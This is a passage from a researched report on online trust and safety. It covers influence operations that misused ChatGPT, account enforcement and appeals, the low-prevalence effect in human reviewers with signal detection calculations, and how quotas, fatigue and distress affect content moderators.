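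The influence campaigns that OpenAI reported on 8 October 2026 also relied on material that looked ordinary when each piece was viewed alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covers one campaign run from Iran and another run by Russians. In the Iranian campaign, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", the operators invented seven journalists and offered small and midsize publications articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors.

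An editor who received one of these pitches saw a competent article and an author's biography. Anyone who read one of the ChatGPT conversations would have seen a user asking for help with an article, as real journalists do. The deception was that the authors were invented, which was much easier to see when the accounts, names and articles were compared. In an earlier threat report, OpenAI (2025), the company explained that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

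The campaign deceived fewer editors than the figure of 100 articles might suggest, because some of the articles were reprints and some never went through an editor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that one fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. Other outlets chose to run the articles. NBC News counted at least 21 by four of the fake authors in the British-based Middle East Monitor, and a small newspaper in Florida published a column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", as Mina (2026) describes in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*.

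Getting past an editor seems to have helped the campaign reach more people. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, although that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The campaign's social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. Across the campaigns it examined, OpenAI found that false stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those spread through fake social media accounts.

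One of the seven names could have exposed the operation earlier. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), "Michael Harrison" had already drawn attention in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The network went on placing articles until October. An editor who knew to search reports of earlier campaigns for new contributors' names might have caught him, but only if those reports included his name.

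The Russian campaign was harder to judge from its publications. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been genuine research by these employees, so a reviewer could have checked every fact in one of their reports and found nothing wrong. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI had found a similar front two months earlier, a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, describes how that campaign built up a credible-looking organisation and then used social media to send people to it.

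OpenAI had evidence that no editor or social network had, because the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The reports were useful but not always reliable, since the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Different companies hold evidence about different parts of a campaign, so sharing information is a natural defence, and there is some evidence that it works. In 2024 OpenAI shared what it knew about a set of fake personas, all on X except one on Instagram, and Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). In October, Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) announced a larger operation against West African scam networks, in which Meta and 14 other technology companies worked with police from ten countries.

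Sharing and linking information also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. To connect separate requests to one campaign, an AI company has to examine what users type, which can include private drafts and messages. Linking accounts on a social network means tracking who uses which device, name or payment card. If one company wrongly suspects someone and passes on the suspicion, that person may lose accounts elsewhere without learning why. Even a real connection can easily mislead. The Russian campaign's local researchers had ties to the operation but apparently knew nothing about it.

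### Acting against accounts

Removing one item does little to stop an operator who can publish another. 9to5Mac, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, notes that fraudulent apps have disappeared from Apple's store and then returned under different developer accounts, and that their owners often run several accounts at once. Platforms therefore act against accounts as well as items, and sometimes against whole networks of accounts. In December 2025, an operation with Thai police and other agencies led to six arrest warrants and the removal of 59,000 accounts, Pages and groups from Meta's platforms.

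Companies now do this on a large scale. Meta (2026) reported in December that it had removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images unless the victim pays. WhatsApp bans tens of millions of accounts a month, often without a recent user report, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*. Google suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, up from 12.7 million the year before, as PPC Land reports. These totals measure how much platforms enforce their rules, but not how much fraud that prevents. Someone who opens 100 accounts and loses 90 adds 90 removals to the count but can still use the other ten.

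Advertiser verification is meant to make replacement accounts harder to obtain. The platform establishes who is behind an account before running its ads, which also gives investigators a name to pursue. Meta has extended verification, particularly in risky areas such as financial investments. In June 2025 it began requiring advertisers of securities in India to verify themselves with the country's financial regulator, and in October it expanded verification for campaigns in Thailand. It announced a further expansion in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

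The evidence that verification reduces scams is still thin. Meta says it has seen signs that verification is working "as part of our broader efforts", so the fall in scam reports can't be credited to verification alone. The rented accounts in Meta's cease-and-desist letters also show that verification can identify an account's owner without identifying the person who is paying to use it. To prevent that, a platform has to keep monitoring how the account is used after the check, for example whether a local bakery starts advertising investments abroad.

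Verification also requires people to give a platform more personal information, which thieves may steal or governments may demand. A large company can easily supply its registration documents, but a sole trader may have to give a home address, and someone who campaigns against a repressive government may decide not to advertise at all. A platform can limit these problems by asking for stronger proof only where fraud does the most harm, as Meta's emphasis on financial ads suggests.

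Mistakes are more serious when a platform judges whole accounts, because wrongly closing an account can cut a business off from its customers, while wrongly rejecting an ad stops only that ad. Apple reported reversing few decisions on appeal. It closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud. Developers appealed in 10,127 cases, and Apple restored 499 accounts, or about 5% of those appeals. Developers also appealed 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%.

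Apple says most of these appeals fail because the accounts and apps were fraudulent or illegal. The low rates could also mean that innocent developers find it hard to prove their case. About 95% of developers whose accounts Apple closed never appealed. If the same 5% of all closures were mistakes, about 9,500 developers wrongly lost their accounts. The true number may well be much lower, because people caught in obvious fraud have little reason to appeal, but we can't tell from the published figures.

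Meta says people will keep an important role in appeals over disabled accounts. These reviewers will need to see the linked accounts and past behaviour that led to the decision. A reviewer who sees only the latest posts may restore a fraudulent account because the posts seem harmless, or uphold a mistaken closure because nothing on the screen explains why the account was suspected.

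## Do reviewers miss violations because they are rare?

Reviewers can pass a violation that is fully visible and that they know how to recognise, because nearly everything they saw before it was harmless. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have measured it in people searching for letters, weapons in luggage and tumours in X-rays. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with content moderators, so any estimate of the effect on moderation has to start from studies of other tasks.

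### Luggage and mammograms

Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published the founding experiment in 2005. Their participants looked for tools on a noisy background, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

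Training offers limited protection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites a study in which newly trained US airport security officers also missed rare threats in simulated bags. The best figures for the very rarest items come from millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game, which Mitroff and Biggs analysed in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Of the game's 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how easy each was to see.

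The strongest evidence from people doing their real jobs comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw. No radiologist reported noticing an added case, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

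The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have worked against their result. But a radiologist in a busy clinic has other demands on their attention, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those demands from that of rarity.

### How the cut-off moves

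People can miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they have become more reluctant to say that they see one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer an impression of harm that could be written as a number. For harmless items the number varies around 0, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For violating items it varies by the same amount around a higher average, d′, which measures how far apart harmful and harmless items appear. The reviewer judges an item violating when its number is above a cut-off, λ. It follows that

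hit rate = Φ(d′ − λ)

λ = −z(false-alarm rate)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value, and z is its inverse. The hit rate is the reviewer's recall, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer judges violating.

To see the effect of a stricter cut-off, suppose a reviewer judges 10,000 items, of which 100 are violations. The violations are either all open (d′ = 3.12) or all disguised (d′ = 1.5).

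| | λ = 1.645 | λ = 2.596 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items wrongly judged violating | 495 | 47 |
| Violations caught, if open | 93 | 70 |
| Violations caught, if disguised | 44 | 14 |

The figures for open violations match the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, but the false-alarm rates are invented. After moving the cut-off, the reviewer misses a quarter of the open violations they would otherwise have caught and more than two thirds of the disguised ones. Rarity therefore makes disguise more effective, because a disguised item gives only a weak impression of harm and the reviewer demands a stronger one when violations are rare.

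The stricter cut-off is not carelessness. With open violations, it cuts the reviewer's total mistakes from 502 to 77. If *p* is the prevalence, the cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes is

λ = d′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ d′

For open violations, this cutoff is 1.56 when half the items are violating and 3.03 when 1% are. The reviewer in the table uses a more lenient cutoff at 1% than the formula gives. For disguised violations at 1%, the formula gives 3.81. A reviewer who followed it would make as few mistakes as possible overall but catch only one disguised violation in 100.

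Evans and colleagues also argue that radiologists' caution about rare events is usually sensible but becomes dangerous when a miss does far more damage than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the odds inside the formula's logarithm shrink by a factor of 20, and the best cut-off for disguised items falls to 1.82. The reviewer then catches 38 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 340 harmless items.

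Whether 340 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged posts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that an airport screener can reject a bag merely because its contents are too cluttered to judge, and a colleague will usually search it by hand. A reviewer who can pass a doubtful post to a specialist can likewise tolerate a lower cut-off than one who can only remove it or leave it up.

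The stricter cut-off may not explain all the extra misses in the clinic. Evans's radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the later session. The formulas give a cut-off of 0.84 in the clinic and 0.61 in the session, but d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. The stricter cut-off alone would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, not to the 30% seen in the clinic. This calculation is rough, because it pools several readers and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also concluded from these data that rarity seems to lower d′ for mammograms.

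People may miss rare targets partly because they spend less time looking. A common model of the effect includes a quitting threshold, the point at which a person stops searching and decides that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people may reach that point sooner and never look at the part of the image that matters.

### Feedback and widening categories

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest synthesis of these experiments. It pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of trials and one with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rarer, people's cut-offs were stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These standard deviations measure variation between participants, so they don't show how far λ moved, but the effect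 is very large by the usual conventions. The synthesis found no reliable change in d′ and no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people found out after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that the person was right to say nothing was there, so they come to expect nothing. The size of this difference is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. The estimate also comes mostly from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

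The average may be too high. Shifts were larger in smaller experiments, which is often a sign that weak results went unpublished. About 140 comparisons were eligible, but fewer than half had enough data to include. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials and few went below 1%, so the synthesis provides little evidence about the rarest kinds of violation. Feedback given only after a block of trials seemed to make no difference, but all six estimates came from one publication.

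In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. In 2018 Levari and colleagues asked people to sort dots by colour, faces by how threatening they looked, and research proposals by whether they were ethical, one at a time. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include borderline cases they would have left out before. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. In the terms used above, λ falls instead of rising.

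Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. Caruso and colleagues describe later sorting experiments in which people widened the category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they got feedback. But in tasks closer to real work, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed most of the narrowing without reliably making people widen the category.

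As in the sorting tasks, a reviewer judges one item at a time against a written category and seldom learns straight away whether the verdict was right. On a queue with little real harassment, a reviewer might therefore start to treat ordinary rudeness as harassment. If λ in the example fell from 1.645 to 1.2, the reviewer would catch 62% of disguised items instead of 44%, but would also wrongly flag 11.5% of harmless items instead of 5%. Widening the category helps catch a disguised item only if something about the item seems slightly wrong, so it wouldn't help with one that reads as perfectly friendly.

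Reviewers who learn the results of appeals may also hear about their false alarms far more often than their misses, because appeals correct only wrongful removals. That would give them a reason to judge less content to be a violation. This is a guess from how appeals work, and no experiment has tested it on moderators.

### Making targets less rare

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one of the seven increased detection of rare targets. Other researchers tried splitting each display in half, or using an eye tracker to show people which parts they had not yet looked at, but neither helped.

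The successful method, described by Chen and Howe, was to insert bursts of frequent targets. After practising on 300 luggage X-rays, half of which contained a target, participants searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. Interspersed among them were ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and in these participants were told whether they had been right. They missed no larger a share of targets in the ordinary images than in the bursts. False alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had moved the cut-off without making participants better at recognising targets. In later studies with baggage screeners and with specialists who check cervical smears, bursts also improved d′.

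Bursts add a lot of work (here, 400 images for every 1,000), and their benefit wears off within a few dozen images. Spreading the extra targets through the work avoids long interruptions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with students who searched for letters. In the last one, 81 students looked for a T or an O in 150 displays, and each letter appeared in 10% of them. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays, or probes, that always contained one of the two letters. Students found 74.4% of the real targets with the probes and 68.7% without them. False alarms stayed below 2% throughout.

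The gain depended heavily on how often a letter appeared in the probes. For the letter in 80% of the probes, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the letter in the other 20%, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, students did no better on a letter that never appeared in the probes. Eye tracking showed that the probes drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing most, which may explain these differences.

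Probes worked even when students got no feedback on them, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, since it makes sure that people notice the targets they missed. The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to moderation, because a T among Ls is hard to find but easy to tell apart once seen, and few judgments about a post's meaning are that clear.

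Airports already use a version of this method. Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately tells screeners if they have spotted a fake. Becker and colleagues cite research that found screeners detected threats better in airports that adopted the system than in those that didn't. Detailed performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from making threats less rare and how much from training or extra vigilance.

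A platform's equivalent is the known-answer item, which already has an established verdict and which the platform places in a queue to test or train reviewers. Reviewing these extra items takes time that could go to second opinions. Chen and Howe tested this tradeoff directly by comparing two arrangements. In one, modelled on breast screening in Victoria, Australia, two people viewed every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person viewed each image at first, and the time saved went to catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% for about the same workload.

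When the targets were letters, the odds were about nine to one that catch trials gave a higher hit rate than double viewing, and six to one that they gave more false alarms. When the targets were blurred discs that imitated tumours, the odds of a higher hit rate were again about nine to one, but false alarms nearly tripled, to around 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. The experiments were small, with 14 initial observers each, mostly students. The discs are probably the better guide to moderation, because harmless items often look like violating ones in moderation too. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, moderators would remove 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless items in the earlier example.

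Rewards might change what people look for without adding items to the queue. Hadjipanayi and colleagues asked online volunteers to search for three targets, some rarer than others, and gave them points towards a lottery for finding them. Volunteers found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets earned more points than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger influence than reward, and the paper cites two earlier studies with contrary results. A platform that paid reviewers a bonus for each violation they found would also have to penalise false alarms to avoid rewarding doubtful removals.

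False feedback about people's performance can also reduce misses, but it increases false alarms. Kunar and colleagues showed 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer, to people without medical training. They told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers but that its members were missing around 40%. That group went on to miss fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but raised more false alarms, with no change in d′. When the researchers gave false figures for both kinds of mistake, people missed as many cancers as those without feedback and still raised more false alarms. Reviewers who discovered the deception would have little reason to trust their scores again. In another of the experiments, people missed fewer cancers without being deceived, after reading about the medical importance of the task.

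Platforms could also choose reviewers who are less likely to miss violations because they are rare. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on a letter search. Students' accuracy when half the displays contained a target correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy when a tenth did. A short test full of violations might help predict who will do well when violations are rare. But both tests used the same letters, and being able to find a T doesn't show that a reviewer knows what a coded phrase means.

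### From search tasks to review queues

Detecting phishing, or fraudulent emails meant to trick people into giving up information or opening malicious files, is closer to moderation than searching for letters is, because people have to read the message. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock gave students emails of which 1%, 5% or 20% were malicious. Students were worse at spotting attacks when they were rarer. Only 33 students took part, each handling 300 emails, so a student at the 1% rate would have seen about three attacks. This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it suggests that rarity matters for messages as well as pictures.

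Few phishing experiments could have detected an effect of rarity. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, for example, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, and acknowledges that phishing makes up a far smaller share of the email most people receive. A realistic rate would require participants to judge many more messages.

Reading for meaning probably removes part of the effect. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, students missed 32% of targets without probes, and in more than half of those misses they had never looked at the target. Someone who reads a two-line comment has seen all of it. Giving up early is a bigger danger with a long video or a crowded picture, where the reviewer may never reach the violation. For short texts, the main risk is that reviewers apply a stricter cut-off for what counts as a violation.

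Filters reduce the problem further by filling review queues with suspicious items. In the first invented example, 24% of escalated posts broke the rules, compared with 1% of all posts on the platform. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in cut-off grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points added to the difference in prevalence. On that basis, the shift between 50% and 24% prevalence would be less than half the average they report. Someone who checks a random sample of all posts, as labellers do when a platform measures prevalence, is much more exposed to the effect than someone who reviews a filtered queue.

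But an enriched queue can still contain very little of any one kind of violation. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which how well people did on each target depended on how often that target appeared, regardless of how common targets were overall. In the invented example of a million posts, 14% of escalated posts are violations but only 2% are disguised ones, and each code or visual trick would be rarer still. Better filters can make this worse, because as they automatically remove more of the open violations, reviewers see fewer violations of any kind, and those that remain are harder to recognise.

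Known-answer items could offset this with a moderate amount of extra work. Raising the share of disguised items in that queue from 2% to 10% would mean adding about nine of them for every 100 real items. Matching the 44% in Chen and Howe's catch trials would mean adding 75. No experiment shows how much a move from 2% to 10% would help reviewers, and people still miss many targets at 10%. The results with letters also suggest that the items should cover the kinds of disguise reviewers are likely to meet, and that practice on one kind may not help with another.

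Most of these remedies change the reviewer's cut-off, which matters only if the reviewer can tell violations from harmless posts. When a reviewer doesn't know a code and nothing in the post hints at it, d′ is zero and the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. To catch half of such posts, the reviewer would have to remove half of the harmless ones too. Rarity therefore better explains why reviewers miss disguises they have been taught than why they miss disguises they have never seen.

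A platform could measure the effect directly by copying Evans's design. It would add disguised items with established verdicts to ordinary queues, slowly enough to keep them rare, and later show the same items to the same reviewers in a session where half the items are violating. Reviewers can't recognise the items they miss in both settings, but rarity may partly explain the ones they miss only in the ordinary queue. To check that the results aren't due to reviewers behaving differently in a test than in normal work, the platform could also vary the rate of items with established verdicts between otherwise similar queues. Evans and colleagues could not do this in a hospital because radiologists would have noticed immediately.

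## Does fatigue make reviewers less accurate?

Tired reviewers probably miss more harmful content, but no published study appears to track working moderators' accuracy through a shift. The idea that fatigue helps disguised content get through is therefore based on research into other kinds of work, interviews with moderators, and theory. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a paper on the design of moderation software, argues that accuracy and speed depend on mental resources that run down without rest. It bases its case for breaks on general models of stress and recovery.

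"Fatigue" can mean four things. A reviewer's attention may fall over a long session. Quotas may leave too little time for each item, even for an alert reviewer. Upsetting material may make it hard to concentrate or to look closely. And after months in the job, reviewers may get used to harmful material, so less of it stands out. Reviewers would miss different disguised items, at different times, depending on the kind of fatigue.

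| Cause | Disguised items that reviewers would miss | When |
|---|---|---|
| Falling attention | Messages hidden in a picture or late in a video | Late in a session, with recovery after rest |
| Time pressure | Anything that needs a closer check, such as an unfamiliar phrase or a link | All day |
| Distress | Items that follow something horrific, or that reviewers avoid looking at closely | After bad material, and more often in reviewers with symptoms |
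| Getting used to it | Mild-looking insults and threats that resemble what reviewers see daily | Increasingly over months |

These are predictions, and no experiment seems to have tested them on disguised content.

### Time per item

Moderators in India routinely receive about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves 15 to 20 seconds for each. The figure comes from research by Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, who interviewed 16 moderators for *To let content be or not be* (2025). In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), Chatterjee reports that moderators had to meet an accuracy target of 95%, and that there is little data on whether working conditions affect their decisions.

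A 95% accuracy target gives little protection against disguised violations because it allows 75 mistakes in 1,500 items. In the invented queue used earlier, about 2% of escalated posts are disguised violations, or roughly 29 in 1,500. A reviewer who approved all 29 and judged everything else correctly would score 98%. If the person checking the verdicts also missed the disguise, the score would be 100%.

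Newton reported in *The Verge* in 2019 on a Facebook contractor in Phoenix whose employees earned $28,800 a year and had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day. They could lose their jobs if checkers found a handful of errors a week. Under such rules, the safest verdict for reviewers is the one they expect a checker to give, which is usually "harmless" for a well-disguised item.

Other accounts describe similar pressure. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites research in which moderators had about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes made thousands of decisions in a shift. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (April 2025) described gruelling targets and little psychological support at the outsourcing firms that large platforms use. Telus, one of these firms, told the Bureau that it offers unlimited wellness breaks. How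 much these breaks help depends on whether moderators' daily targets are reduced when they take them.

Chatterjee watched moderators work over screen sharing. They chose items they could judge quickly and left the complex ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators tended to remove it. They also relied on automated tools to remove flagged words because this was faster than assessing posts themselves. Time pressure therefore seems to cause both wrongful removals and wrongful approvals. A post with a suspicious word may be removed without anyone considering the context, while a well-disguised post may be approved quickly because it looks like an easy case.

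The contractor TaskUs reports in *Impact of moderate severity content on moderator well being* that less severe material often takes its moderators longer, because they have to engage with it more deeply to decide whether it breaks the rules. Rushing this work can lower their accuracy and quality scores. These findings come from interviews and include no figures for the size of the drop, but they are directly relevant to disguised content, which usually looks mild. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls for an end to productivity targets on egregious content. That could spare reviewers a good deal of harm, but a disguised item would probably stay in a queue that still had targets, where reviewers could still be rushed.

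An invented example shows how tiredness and quotas could combine to reduce closer checks. Suppose a reviewer works for seven hours of an eight-hour shift, has a quota of 1,500 items, and needs 12 seconds for an ordinary item. Judging them all takes five hours, leaving two for closer checks. If an item takes 90 seconds in total when it is checked closely, the reviewer can check 92 items, or about 6%. Now suppose tiredness adds three seconds to every ordinary item but makes the reviewer no worse at judging what is on the screen. Only 45 minutes remain, enough for 36 checks, so the reviewer does less than half as many of the checks that might expose a disguise.

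Some platforms allow far more time. *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (Roberts, Wood and Eadon, 2023) describes a mid-size chat platform where the researchers interviewed 19 staff in 2020. The company expected established moderators to handle 500 user reports a week, which allows nearly five minutes each in a 40-hour week. Moderators could opt out of some types of content, see background information about a reported message and ask colleagues for a second opinion. One said gore was obvious within two seconds, while the team once debated election misinformation for an hour or two. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether the extra time produced better decisions.

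### Accuracy over a long session

People who repeat the same small task for weeks can keep the quality of their work steady. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed millions of pieces of work about ordinary images from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks of a given kind.

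| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Checking is the closest of these tasks to moderation. Workers gave yes-or-no verdicts on 50 items in about three minutes, less than four seconds each. The typical worker in the table spent about six hours on it in total, and workers' accuracy did not fall.

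The result is evidence against the idea that repetition alone wears people down. But these workers chose when to work, so anyone who felt tired could stop before their quality dropped, and the table excludes anyone who quit before 100 tasks. In a further experiment with 1,134 workers, those whose work fell below a demanding standard often left instead of improving. The workers also had two and a half hours to finish a four-minute writing task, so they were under no time pressure.

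Moderators often have much less freedom than the crowd workers Hata and colleagues studied. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* describes close management that can leave moderators feeling unable to take breaks. Hata and colleagues contrast their result with US Air Force research in which airmen's mental performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts. A moderator with a fixed shift and a quota is in some ways closer to the airmen, while one who can pause without penalty may be closer to the crowd workers, although Hata and colleagues also cite evidence that people misjudge how much rest they need.

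Hata and colleagues compared each person's accuracy at the beginning and end of their whole time on a task, which could last weeks. If accuracy dipped every afternoon and recovered overnight, they could easily have missed it. They also counted an answer as correct when it matched the majority of other workers' answers. This worked well for ordinary images, but if a disguise fooled most workers, this method would have counted their wrong answers as correct.

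*Social Turing Tests* (2012) tested people on real deception by asking them to tell fake social media profiles from genuine ones. Experts and crowd workers both got faster as they went on. The experts stayed as accurate, but the crowd workers tended to get worse, which the paper attributes to fatigue. Professional reviewers have more training than the crowd workers but may have less interest in each case than the experts, so it isn't obvious which group they would resemble.

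People also put in less effort over time when they check facts. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) studied crowd workers who judged whether statements were true and could search the web for evidence. They spent much longer on the first statements than on the last, and tended to make fewer searches as they went on. Average time per statement was 222 seconds in the first of four batches and 140 in the fourth, and the quality of judgments fell in later batches. Practice may explain some of the speed, but a reviewer of disguised content who stops searching loses the best chance of learning what an unfamiliar phrase means.

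### Distress

There is much better evidence about moderators' health than about their accuracy. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators between June 2021 and August 2024, recruiting them through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the cut-off for probable depression.

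The number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing material did not predict how severe their symptoms were. Moderators had worse symptoms if they found their unwanted memories of the material more upsetting, or if they had told fewer people about their work. Depression was also worse among those who thought their employer cared less about wellness. Gauthier and colleagues caution that most moderators spent four hours a day or less on distressing material, perhaps because employers capped it, so the survey could have missed an effect of longer exposure.

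The same study compared 19 US moderators with 26 people in technology support or data labelling, using questionnaires and clinical interviews. Five of the moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one, so the questionnaire alone would overstate how many moderators have PTSD. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, but none of the other workers did. Eleven moderators had a history of major depression, as did seven of the comparison group. Nobody had assessed these people before they started their jobs, so the differences may partly predate the work.

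Among 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, Spence and DeMarco found that those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But the moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, so those who were already struggling may have counted more of it.

Courts have dealt with the same harm. Roberts and colleagues note that in 2020 Facebook settled a lawsuit over inadequate mental health support for $52 million, in a case covering more than 11,000 workers. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was work-related. Like the surveys, these cases concern the work's effects on moderators and don't show that distressed moderators make more mistakes.

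Depression and PTSD may make reviewers less accurate, because poor concentration is a common symptom of both. A reviewer who is still thinking about a violent video may give the next, ordinary-looking post less attention. But many people with symptoms do careful work, and some may become more vigilant.

Contractors could probably find out whether fatigue makes reviewers less accurate, since they already keep quality scores. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* (de Villa, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used surveys of 336 TaskUs moderators in the Philippines, taken every six months for up to five years. The surveys covered burnout, stress and resilience, but the study did not compare the results with the quality of the moderators' decisions. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*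 (2025) followed people in a resilience training programme for 18 months and also measured how they felt.

Linking health surveys to quality scores would need strong safeguards. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who worried about the confidentiality of wellbeing services were more distressed. Moderators who fear losing their jobs over an honest answer may hide their symptoms, which would hurt them and make the data less reliable.

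### Getting used to harmful content

Moderators often become less sensitive to what they see. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a review of how such workers cope, describes this as an adaptation that seems to develop naturally with exposure. It could make them more or less accurate. A calmer reviewer may be able to study a disturbing picture more carefully, and experienced reviewers know codes that newcomers don't. But someone who sees open threats all day may come to regard a veiled one as ordinary talk.

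In the closest experiment on working moderators, *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024), Lin, Savio and colleagues tested whether repeating a claim makes moderators more likely to believe it. They asked 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, to rate how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, the moderators judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines.

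In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some judged how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, when they first saw them. This removed the effect of repetition for false headlines.

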